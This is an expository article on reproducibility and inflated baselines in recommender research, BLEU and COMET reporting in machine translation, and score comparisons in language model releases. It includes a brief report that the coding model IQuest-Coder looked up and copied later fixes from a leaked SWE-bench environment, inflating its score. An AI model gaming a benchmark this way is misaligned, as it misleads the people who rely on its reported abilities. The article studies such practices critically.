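Most recommenders produce a list of items the user may want, rather than predicting star ratings. To test them, researchers hide some items from the recommender and check whether those items appear on its list. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) tested whether neural networks had improved these lists.

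To avoid selecting only weak papers, they collected every long paper that proposed a deep learning method for this task at four leading conferences (KDD, SIGIR, WWW and RecSys) from 2015 to 2018, 18 in all. They looked for working code and usable data. If either was missing, they wrote to the authors and waited 30 days. They could reproduce seven of the 18 papers (39%). For those seven, they kept each paper's own data and scoring and added simple baselines, each tuned with 35 trials.

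One of these baselines recommends items similar to those the user already has. Two items are similar if the same people chose both:

similarity = (number of people who chose both) / (√(people who chose the first) × √(people who chose the second) + h)

The shrink term, h, is an example of why tuning matters. Suppose one person has seen two obscure films and nobody else has seen either. With h = 0, the films' similarity is 1/1 = 1, a perfect match based on one viewer. With h = 10, it is 1/11, or 0.09. For two popular films with 400 viewers each, 300 of them shared, the same change lowers the similarity only from 0.75 to 0.73. One of the seven papers included this baseline without a shrink term, and another tuned only the number of similar items to consider.

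| Neural method | Result against tuned simple methods |
|---|---|
| CMN | Behind on two datasets; on the third, behind a list of the most popular items |
| MCRec | Behind the item-similarity method on all three metrics |
| CVAE | Behind on lists of 50; ahead on some longer lists |
| CDL | Behind on lists of 50; ahead on some longer lists |
| NeuMF | Behind on Pinterest; ahead on MovieLens, but behind a tuned linear model there |
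| SpectralCF | Behind every personalised method |
| Mult-VAE | 10–20% ahead; roughly level with a tuned linear model on one metric, ahead on another |

The table shows that some of the six methods usually said to have lost, out of seven, won under certain conditions. Mult-VAE was a real advance over the simplest methods.

Some papers had other faults. The original code for MCRec and NeuMF used the test score to decide when to stop training. SpectralCF beat every baseline by a wide margin on its published MovieLens split, but popular films appeared in that test set far more often than a random split would produce. On new random splits, SpectralCF's lists of 20 films included 18.4% of the hidden films, and a list of the 20 most popular films included 18.5%. The SpectralCF team did not explain the difference between the published split and a random one.

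NeuMF had meanwhile become a standard baseline in later papers. Because simple methods often beat NeuMF, a new network that beats it may still lose to them, and the next paper may then use that network as its baseline. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, the extended study by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), reported that simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 reproducible neural methods.

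### Six versions of GRU4Rec

A baseline can also score too low because the code does not implement the method faithfully. In *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility*, Hidasi and Czapp (2023) examined GRU4Rec, a 2015 neural network, with Hidasi as lead author, that predicts which item a visitor to an online shop will view next. The official code uses Theano, a discontinued library, so other programmers wrote versions for newer libraries.

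They compared six of these with the original. One, in Microsoft's published collection of recommenders, was a different algorithm under the same name. The other five lacked the option of using one vector per item for both input and scoring, which matters a lot on some datasets. Four also had bugs or hard-coded settings that hurt accuracy. During testing, one version carried its summary of a visitor's clicks into the next visitor's session. Another started with a wrong value that stopped it from learning properly.

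The table shows how often the item a visitor viewed next was among the program's top 20 guesses, on data from the RetailRocket shop. The official program scored 49.5% with every feature on. The last column gives its score after Hidasi and Czapp turned off the features missing from the other version.

| Version | As released | After bug fixes | Official program with the same features |
|---|---|---|---|
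| GRU4REC-pytorch | 6.2% | 28.1% | 33.8% |
| Torch-GRU4Rec | 38.3% | – | 42.5% |
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | 4.4% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| KerasGRU4Rec | 31.5% | 39.6% | 42.4% |
| Recpack | 24.4% | 28.7% | 42.4% |

Missing features alone lowered scores by 7 to 16 points, and bugs lowered them by up to 29 more. In the worst case, on another dataset, the mean reciprocal rank was 99.63% below the original's. Two versions were also too slow for large data. On the largest dataset, one pass through the training data took six minutes with the official program and 34 hours with KerasGRU4Rec.

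The comparison probably exaggerates the losses somewhat. Hidasi and Czapp chose the settings with 200 trials of the official program and used them for the other versions too, which might have done better with their own. We also don't know how many published comparisons these programs spoiled. Papers report inconsistent scores for GRU4Rec, and two of the faulty versions had more than 200 stars each on GitHub, but most papers don't say which version they ran, so readers usually can't tell whether a low score is due to the method or a bug.

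Hidasi and Czapp ask whether the researcher who used the program or the volunteer who wrote it is responsible in such a case, and leave the question open. They advise researchers to use the official code or check the substitute against it, and to name the version in the paper. They also released complete versions for two current libraries.

### How much tuning a baseline is owed

The guidelines in *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) call for at least 40 trials of Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results so far to choose the next settings to try. Rendle and colleagues doubt that setting a minimum number of trials is enough. A search covers only the settings and ranges that someone thought to include, and it may leave out things an expert does automatically, such as shuffling the data or stopping training early. Their own results support this doubt, since eight trials in the right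 range did better than whatever earlier authors had done.

The developers of KGIN, a 2021 recommender, gave every model in their comparison vectors of 64 numbers "for a fair comparison". Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, call this a methodological error, because the best size differs between models. The MovieLens results support this. Ordinary matrix factorization had an error of 0.7756 with 64 numbers per vector and 0.7720 with 512. That reduction is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring methods among the eleven new ones.

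The critics are open to the same objection, since they tune the old methods but usually run the new ones with their published settings. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues defend this by arguing that the original authors had already chosen their best settings for the same data. Rendle and colleagues concede that the newer MovieLens methods might also improve with more care. Their re-run therefore shows that the papers had not demonstrated progress, not that the new methods are worse. Complex models do sometimes beat extensively tuned traditional ones, as in a study of graph-based recommenders cited by Shehzad and colleagues.

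### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The same problems persist in recent work. Shehzad and colleagues studied recommenders that try to infer what a user wants to do, such as browse or buy a gift. Of 13 papers from leading venues, five had code that ran (38%, almost the same share as in 2019). Each of these five recommenders performed worse than at least one traditional method.

Two of these papers show how weak baselines carry over from one paper to the next. The DCCF paper (2023) fixed the vectors of all baselines at 32 numbers. The BIGCF paper (2024) followed the same set-up, and most of the baseline scores that appear in both papers are identical. On data from Gowalla, a service where users shared their locations, the tuned item-similarity method found 23.5% of the hidden items with lists of 20. BIGCF found 20.8%, an apparent improvement on DCCF's 18.7%.

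KGIN's published split of the Last-FM music data also had overlap between training and test data, which affected 17,290 of 23,566 users. KGIN took almost 33 hours to train on its largest dataset, where the item-similarity method was more accurate and took under two and a half minutes.

In *Diffusion Models for Recommendation* (September 2025), Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach tested four recommenders based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. They ran each one ten times with its published settings and counted a result as reproduced if it was stable and close to the original. By that standard, they reproduced 1 of 12 metrics for CF-Diff and 1 of 18 for GiffCF. At least one baseline tuned with 50 trials beat these two on every dataset and metric. Benigni and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion models may have had less tuning, but say they aimed to find out whether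 the original papers had used baselines strong enough to support their claims.

Researchers who build diffusion recommenders have responded with better test software. In *Eval4DiRec*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept the need for well-controlled baselines but argue that existing software ignores choices specific to diffusion, such as how many steps the model takes to remove noise. Their software keeps these choices fixed for 14 models. All 14 are diffusion models, so ranking them can't show whether any beats a well-tuned older method.

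RecSys, the field's main conference, has had a separate track for reproducibility papers since 2020. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) surveys the track's first six years and finds 17 papers that re-examined a single earlier work, ten of them within two years of the original. The track's most cited paper, with 365 citations, is a 2020 comparison of matrix factorization with NeuMF's approach. Hidasi and Czapp's paper had 14 citations by February 2026, although GRU-based models like GRU4Rec are among the six methods that papers in the track use most.

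## Machine translation: BLEU scores copied from paper to paper

BLEU, the main metric in machine translation, gives different scores for the same translation depending on settings that papers often leave out. A score copied from an earlier paper can therefore be misleading if the new paper used different settings, even when everyone ran their systems properly. In recommender research, by contrast, the baselines scored too low because researchers ran them badly.

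### How BLEU works

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) dates from 2002. It measures how much a program's translation overlaps with a reference, which is a human translation of the same text. The overlap is counted in n-grams of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of word pairs, and so on. An n-gram counts as a match at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so extra repetitions of "the" don't raise the score. For a whole test set, the usual method adds up the counts from all sentences before dividing.

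BP is the brevity penalty, which stops a program from scoring well by leaving out words it is likely to get wrong. If the output has c words and the reference has r, then BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. An output of 90 words against a reference of 100 loses about a tenth of its score. Researchers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100 and report it in BLEU points.

The thesis *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes BLEU as good at spotting poor translations and large improvements. But most published improvements are small, and BLEU's settings matter when differences are small.

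The most important setting is tokenisation, the rule for cutting text into words. Suppose the reference is "She sold her second-hand car in May." and a program writes "She sold her second-hand car last May." The table shows the output's score under three rules, each applied to both sentences. The two sentences are the same length under every rule, so BP is 1.

| Rule | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
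| Cut at spaces only | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 64.3 |
| Also separate the full stop | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 59.5 |
| Also split "second-hand" in two | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 66.1 |

The program makes the same single mistake in every row, but the scores differ by up to 6.6 points. Separating the full stop adds a matching word and a matching pair, but also a three-word and a four-word sequence that don't match. Splitting "second-hand" adds a match at every length. In a test set of thousands of sentences these effects partly cancel, so the differences are smaller.

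### One output, several scores

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured how large they remain. He took the output of one anonymous online system from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest, and scored it in 12 language directions. He prepared the output and the reference in four ways:

- "basic" used the tokeniser from Moses, a popular translation toolkit.
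- "split" also broke up compounds, such as "rich-text".
- "metric" left the text alone and let WMT's official scoring program do the tokenising.
- "unk" replaced rare words with a placeholder.

The table shows four of the 12 directions.

| Preparation | German to English | English to Russian | English to Turkish | English to Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basic | 31.2 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 22.2 |
| split | 31.7 | 33.3 | 18.7 | 22.6 |
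| metric | 33.0 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| unk | 31.4 | 33.8 | 20.6 | 25.4 |

Without "unk", the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged about 1.0 point and reached 1.8 for German to English. Ignoring capitalization raised most scores further. The same German-to-English output scored 31.2 with the basic method and 34.2 with WMT's program with case ignored.

The official program gave the highest of the first three scores for German to English but the lowest for English to Russian, so a reader can't convert one kind of score into another by adding a fixed amount.

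The "unk" row shows a hypothetical case, but Post thought it could easily happen. Older translation systems replaced rare words with a placeholder to keep their vocabulary small, and a researcher who did the same to the reference would make those words easier to match. Post admitted that an early version of his workflow had processed the reference, which shifted his scores by half a point.

Scores also depend on the number of reference translations and the version of the test set. The 2017 test set for English to Finnish has two reference translations, and the online system scored 22.04 against one of them and 25.25 against both. For English to German in 2014, WMT released two versions of the test set, one with 2,737 sentences and a later one with 3,004. Many researchers didn't know this and never said which version they had used.

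Post then tried to work out which settings seven influential papers had used, but he could not tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Another research group had split compounds and mentioned it only on a web page.

His remedy was a program called SacreBLEU, which downloads the test set and keeps the reference away from the user. The user supplies untokenised text, and the program tokenises it in the same way as WMT. Next to the score, it prints a version string, a line of short codes that records the settings.

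In Post's example, the version string records case-sensitive scoring, translation from English to German, one reference translation, exponential smoothing (which handles n-gram lengths with no matches), the WMT 2014 test set, WMT's "13a" tokeniser, and version 1.2.10 of the program. Two scores with the same version string are comparable. Post followed the example of research on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, where everyone had used one scoring program for decades and could safely compare scores across papers.

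### How often papers copied scores

For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020, each comparing at least two translation systems. They noted which metrics each paper used, whether it copied scores from earlier papers, whether it tested for statistical significance, and whether it used SacreBLEU.

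Copying was rare before 2015. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their systems with scores copied from other papers. These figures are probably too low, because papers that copied scores without any sign of it were counted as not copying.

Significance testing, by contrast, peaked in 2011, when 65.0% of papers did it, and declined sharply after 2016. SacreBLEU use grew gradually from 2018 but was still far from standard in 2020, and some papers that copied scores did not use it. Nearly all papers (98.8%) reported BLEU, and 74.3% relied on it alone, with no other metric or human judges. That share was 82.1% in 2019 and 2020.

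A copied score also reflects the other team's training data. Marie and colleagues found that 38.5% of all papers from 2019 and 2020 copied scores and drew conclusions from systems whose data were not identical. The share that copied scores at all was close to this, so hardly any of the copying papers seem to have compared systems with identical data.

To test how much data preparation affects BLEU, researchers trained the same English-to-German system several times, changing only how they prepared the training data. Dropping sentence pairs longer than 60 tokens, rather than those longer than 120, lowered BLEU from 30.9 to 26.6. Researchers filter data this way so routinely that they rarely mention it.

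In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) relied on BLEU alone, copied some of the scores, used neither SacreBLEU nor a significance test, and compared systems trained on different data.

### How a copied score can reverse a ranking

Marie and colleagues also scored entries from the 2020 WMT contest after preparing the text in several common ways. In the Japanese-to-English task, NiuTrans led with 26.6 BLEU and Tohoku-AIP-NTT was second with 25.5, both computed by SacreBLEU with the same settings. In the Chinese-to-English task, WeChat_AI led with 36.9 and Volctrans had 36.6. The table shows how the scores of the two trailing systems changed when Marie and colleagues varied only how they prepared the output and the reference.

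| Preparation | Tohoku-AIP-NTT (leader: 26.6) | Volctrans (leader: 36.9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| All lower case | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Punctuation standardised | 25.5 | 37.8 |
| Tokenised | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Tokenised, punctuation standardised | 26.8 | 38.5 |
| The same with finer ("aggressive") tokenising | 27.8 | 39.5 |

The translations are identical in every row, but if the Tohoku team had copied 26.6 into their own table and tokenised their own output before scoring it, they would have appeared to lead by as much as 1.2 points. Volctrans could have gained a 2.6-point lead in the same way.

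The reversed ranking happens to agree with the human judges, who put Tohoku-AIP-NTT and Volctrans first in their respective tasks. It also agrees with chrF, a metric that compares short runs of characters and depends much less on tokenisation. But a careless comparison can just as easily favour a worse system. Both the fair and the unfair comparison show that BLEU is a weak guide to which of two good systems is better.

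A significance test would catch some of these mistakes, but a researcher who copies a score usually can't run one, because the standard test needs both systems' translations and a copied score comes without them. The test draws many random samples of sentences from the test set, allowing repeats, and checks how often one system beats the other.

The size of a BLEU gap is no substitute for a significance test. Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in the Tohoku output with a single word repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7 because the extra words counted as wrong output, but the difference was not statistically significant.

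*Seven recommendations for machine translation evaluation* (2020) advises against relying too much on these tests for automatic metrics. It suggests training several copies of a system from different random starting points and looking for gains larger than the spread between them, or better still, asking human judges. That advice also rules out copying scores, since a single copied score shows no spread. The paper warns researchers not to drop good practice just to be comparable with earlier work.

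Researchers probably also kept using BLEU so that they could compare their results with earlier ones, though the way they reported it made many of those comparisons invalid. Marie and colleagues counted 108 new metrics proposed in the 2010s, and 89% of them never appeared in a conference paper on translation other than the one that introduced them. Reviewers sometimes asked for BLEU, and one in 2017 was "rather suspicious" of a paper that had left it out.

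Specialists already knew this. The blog post *Machine Translation Weekly 85* (2021) called the lack of empirical support for the field's claims "the elephant in the room". Marie and colleagues proposed giving papers one point each for a better metric or human judges, a significance test, comparable scores, and identical data. The average paper's score fell over the decade.

### Reporting since 2020

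More researchers now use SacreBLEU. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, examined 345 translation papers from two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023. Of the 341 that used BLEU, 183 (54%) referred to SacreBLEU, and 122 (36%) left it unclear how the score had been computed. A reference to SacreBLEU doesn't guarantee that every score in a table came from it.

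Cavalin and colleagues didn't count copied scores, and no later survey seems to have repeated that part of the 2021 study, so it is unknown whether copying has become rarer. Marie, who led the 2021 study, later wrote in *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU* that he had found the same misuse in evaluations of large models, including GPT-3.

Cavalin and colleagues also found that only 10 of the papers reported whether they had computed BLEU from counts added up over the whole test set, which is the standard method, or averaged the BLEU scores of individual sentences. Most of the papers probably used the standard method. Across 492 system outputs, the standard method gave a mean of 29 points and the sentence average gave 39, and the two correlated only weakly (0.48). Cavalin and colleagues recommend the sentence average because it agreed much better with human judges. If researchers adopt it and still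 call it BLEU, scores will rise by about ten points on average without any improvement in translation, and tables that mix old and new scores will be useless for comparing systems.

### COMET and its versions

Some researchers have moved to learned metrics, especially COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It predicts a rating from the source text, the output and usually a reference, and it agrees with human judges much better than BLEU does. Only 10.4% of the papers in Cavalin and colleagues' survey used COMET, but that survey ended in 2023.

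COMET doesn't need the user to choose a tokeniser, but there are many COMET models, and they give different scores. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked at 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that at least 50 (12%) reported COMET scores without naming the model. Readers can't safely compare those scores with any others.

Naming the COMET model is not enough either. Zouhar and colleagues scored one system's output with the same COMET model under an old and a current version of the software.

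| Direction | Software 1.1.2 | Software 2.2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.796 | 0.837 |
| English to Chinese | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| German to English | 0.851 | 0.855 |
| Chinese to English | 0.795 | 0.803 |

As with Post's results, the difference can raise or lower a score. The old version installs without warning on computers that run Python 3.7, a discontinued version of the programming language. A researcher still on Python 3.7 can publish scores that nobody with a newer Python will get. The 12% doesn't include such cases, because Zouhar and colleagues only checked whether papers named the model.

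COMET can also hide mistakes that BLEU would reveal. When Zouhar and colleagues scored Russian translations as if they were Ukrainian, the COMET score fell only from 0.832 to 0.807, a smaller change than the one between software versions for English to German. A file of empty lines still scored 0.335 for English to German, but its BLEU score would be zero. Zouhar and colleagues therefore advise running BLEU or chrF alongside COMET.

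They also released sacreCOMET, a small program modelled on Post's that prints a line with the versions of Python and COMET, the numerical precision and the name of the model. It includes precision because running COMET with 8-bit numbers, which saves memory, raised the English-to-German score from 0.822 to 0.852. Using 8-bit numbers also reduced how often COMET agreed with human judges on which of two systems was better, from 88.5% of the time at full precision to 38.5%.

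## Language model releases: comparison tables built from other developers' reports

Developers of large language models, like translation researchers, copy scores from one another and often measure under different settings. A company that releases a model usually publishes a report or blog post with a table comparing it with competing models. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), these announcements have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place to compare models, and the builders choose which benchmarks to highlight.

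### Where the comparison scores come from

Of the 40 release reports in Türkoğlu's sample, 22 copied competitors' scores and 8 re-ran competitors. One of the 22 is *Big Bird*, whose results table included the inflated 97.4 for IMDB. It is unclear whether another 11 reports copied any scores. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation, but only one of these, on the model Mistral 7B, also re-ran every competitor.

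Türkoğlu started from the 171 language model designs in Hugging Face's main software library in November 2026 and followed the paper link in each one's documentation. That left 64 eligible reports, from which he drew 40 at random, spread over 2020 to 2026. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded the reports and had to give a word-for-word quotation for each answer. A script checked that each quotation was in the report, and a third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements.

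The script can't check whether a model correctly interpreted the sentence it quoted. The two models gave the same answer about copied scores for 82% of the reports and disagreed on about seven, so the count of 22 could be off by a few. The sample also leaves out 80 designs whose documentation links to no paper, as well as closed models such as GPT and Claude. Four of the ten sampled reports from 2025 re-ran every competitor, compared with four of the 30 from other years. This may reflect better practice, but the numbers are small.

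### Why one model gets several scores

Even on a simple benchmark, developers rarely test in exactly the same way. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four answer options each. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, looks at four public programs for scoring it. All four word the prompt differently, and their default temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, is 0, 0.5 or 1.

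The table gives examples of how much such choices matter. Most are from Epoch AI. The GLM-5.2 figure is from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| What differed | Model and benchmark | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording and temperature | gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond | Scores from 74% to 80% |
| Using the developer's own prompt | GLM-5.2 on three maths benchmarks | 5–10% lower without it |
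| Software that operates the model as an agent | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Up to 11% |
| The same | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15% |
| Interface for sending requests | MiniMax's model on tau-bench (customer service) | 23 points, according to MiniMax |

The first effect could be chance, because with 198 questions and an accuracy near 77%, the standard error is about 3 points. The larger effects come from tests in which the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools that the tester supplies.

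Testers also differ in how they extract the answer. Many programs look for the word "Answer:" followed by a letter and give no points for anything else. Under this rule, Yi-34B-Chat, a 2023 model, scored 15% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

The number of worked examples in the prompt also affects scores, especially for older models that might not answer with a letter without them. The convention for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, is five examples. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that developers were reporting scores with non-standard prompting, citing Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra as an example.

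A developer can also use more computing power on each question. Suppose a model picks the right option in 60% of its attempts at a question and the same wrong option in the other 40%. If the developer asks five times and submits the majority answer, that answer will be right 68% of the time. The same model's score can therefore differ by several points between single attempts and majority votes.

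Scores for models with downloadable weights can also depend on which company hosts them. Epoch AI sent GPQA Diamond questions to the same open models at different hosts. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and others refused requests when they were busy. The setting for how long gpt-oss should reason never reached Amazon's service, so the model performed equally well at all three levels. Hosts had more trouble with GLM-4.6, a new model at the time, than with the established Qwen3, yet most people want an independent score in the first weeks after a release.

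A fault in the test environment can also inflate a score. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench because its environment contained the complete history of each software project, including later fixes, which the model looked up and copied. A developer who goes by Xeophon spotted the leak, but the model had already attracted a lot of attention.

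### The MMLU dispute of 2023

Hugging Face ran every model on its Open LLM Leaderboard itself, with one program, to avoid these problems. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA, the leader at the time, scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the programs used to score models on MMLU.

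The original program, by the Berkeley group that created MMLU, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next word, and takes the most probable letter as its answer. Stanford's HELM takes the most probable next word, which can be any word, and counts it as correct only if it is the right letter. The program behind the leaderboard, EleutherAI's harness, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including their text.

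Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives "The" a probability of 35%, B 30%, A 15%, and the other two letters less. The original program marks the model right, and HELM marks it wrong. The harness also multiplies in the probability of every word after the letter, so longer answers tend to score lower. If B continues with ten words at 50% each and A with only four, A wins (0.9% against 0.03%) and the harness marks the model wrong too. Dividing by the length, which is optional, reduces this effect.

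Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B scored 7.8 points higher than Falcon-40B with the original program and 3.9 points lower with the harness. The harness also favoured weak models. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, scored higher with it than with the other two programs, where it did barely better than guessing. An identical copy of LLaMA-65B tested with the harness would have looked 15 points worse in a table that used Meta's own figure for the original model.

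A bug caused part of the gap. The harness split prompts and answers into tokens, the word fragments a model processes, in a way that put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. After the developers merged two fixes, a user in the leaderboard's discussion on Hugging Face wrote that the LLaMA scores looked normal. Hugging Face then adopted a new version of the harness that matched the original program and reran all the models. Using one protocol made the models comparable in principle, but the bug penalised one family of models more than the others, and users found it only because they could compare the scores with Meta's figure.

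### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B and called it the world's top open-source model. VentureBeat repeated the claim in its headline, *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world*, before outsiders had tested the model. Shumer had made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on data from Glaive, a company he had invested in. Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* quotes his claim that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested".

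Anyone could download Reflection 70B. According to OODA Loop's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud*, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, posted on 7 September that Reflection had the same MMLU score as the older Llama 3 70B and a much lower one than Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer blamed a problem with the upload, but Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reports that Artificial Analysis couldn't match his scores on his private version of the model either. According to Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* (2024), Shumer apologised on 10 September, and Sahil Chaudhary, Glaive's founder, admitted that he could not reproduce the scores.

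About a month after the launch, Chaudhary published a post-mortem with new scores and released the model, training data and evaluation code. The table compares his scores with the original claims, as given in VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024).

| Benchmark | Claimed | Re-measured by Chaudhary | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
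| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |

Chaudhary found that the evaluation code mishandled responses from an external service, which inflated the scores on MATH and GSM8K. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the claimed score of 99.2% meant 11 mistakes and the new score means 63. According to DailyAI's *Is Reflection 70B the most powerful open-source LLM or a scam?*, some early testers had doubted the 99.2% from the start because some of the official answers in GSM8K are wrong. The same reasoning would have cast doubt on the 97.42% for IMDB.

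The bug doesn't explain the failure Artificial Analysis found on MMLU, where Chaudhary's new score was even higher than the original claim. Faulty files might explain why the public version fell short, since he conceded that he and Shumer had not checked whether others could download and run the model. They would not explain why the private version also fell short. Some users suspected that the private version had passed questions on to Anthropic's Claude, which Chaudhary denied. Others pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model to fit the story. Chaudhary's figures come from the supplier's own re-run, so they are weaker evidence than the tests by Artificial Analysis.

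### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, the public decides the scores. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators, LMArena, then fit a score to every model so that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

With a lead of 100 points, a model wins 64% of the time. With a lead of 17 points, it wins 52%.

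On LMArena, some developers could choose which of their scores to publish, though they cannot supply their own evaluation code or copy a rival's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified unreleased models on the site between January and March 2025: 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. LMArena published a score only for the version that the developer released.

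The best of many scores tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is partly luck. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the formula above gives a standard error of about 6 points. By a rough calculation, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about two standard errors too high, or about 13 points.

In a test, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

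LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. This is right, but a developer who sees both scores and publishes only one can always pick the higher.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models of varying quality and reported two gains that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena objected that these gains depend on how much variation the simulation assumes. It estimated that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this effect shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. This estimate is close to the rough calculation for luck alone. The rest of the simulated gain comes from finding a version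 that people actually prefer, which LMArena considers a good use of the site.

The programmer Simon Willison found LMArena's first reply disappointing. He wrote on his blog that hiding the losing scores encourages developers to game the system and deprives readers of information about how good a company's models usually are.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. The prompts are useful for training. A model won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, ArenaHard, when 70% of its fine-tuning data came from the Arena, and 23.5% when none did. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

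Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes competing models and had submitted some to the Arena. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule requiring every private score to be published permanently.

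In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how many versions a developer could have tried before its lead stopped being statistically convincing, since outsiders don't know the actual number. The answer depends on how similar the versions are, because trying near-identical versions gives a developer fewer chances of a lucky high score. In their examples, 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 unrelated ones.

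In an analysis of 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing in 391 pairs, even if its developer had tried only one version. One of the three remaining leads would stop being convincing if the developer had tried three or more versions. Hidden selection therefore matters for few of these rankings, mainly because most of the leads were unconvincing even without it.

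### Developers' scores against independent ones

On simple question-and-answer benchmarks, developers' own scores are now usually within about 3 points of independent ones. Epoch AI compared the two on GPQA Diamond for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, all released by 2025.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
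| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

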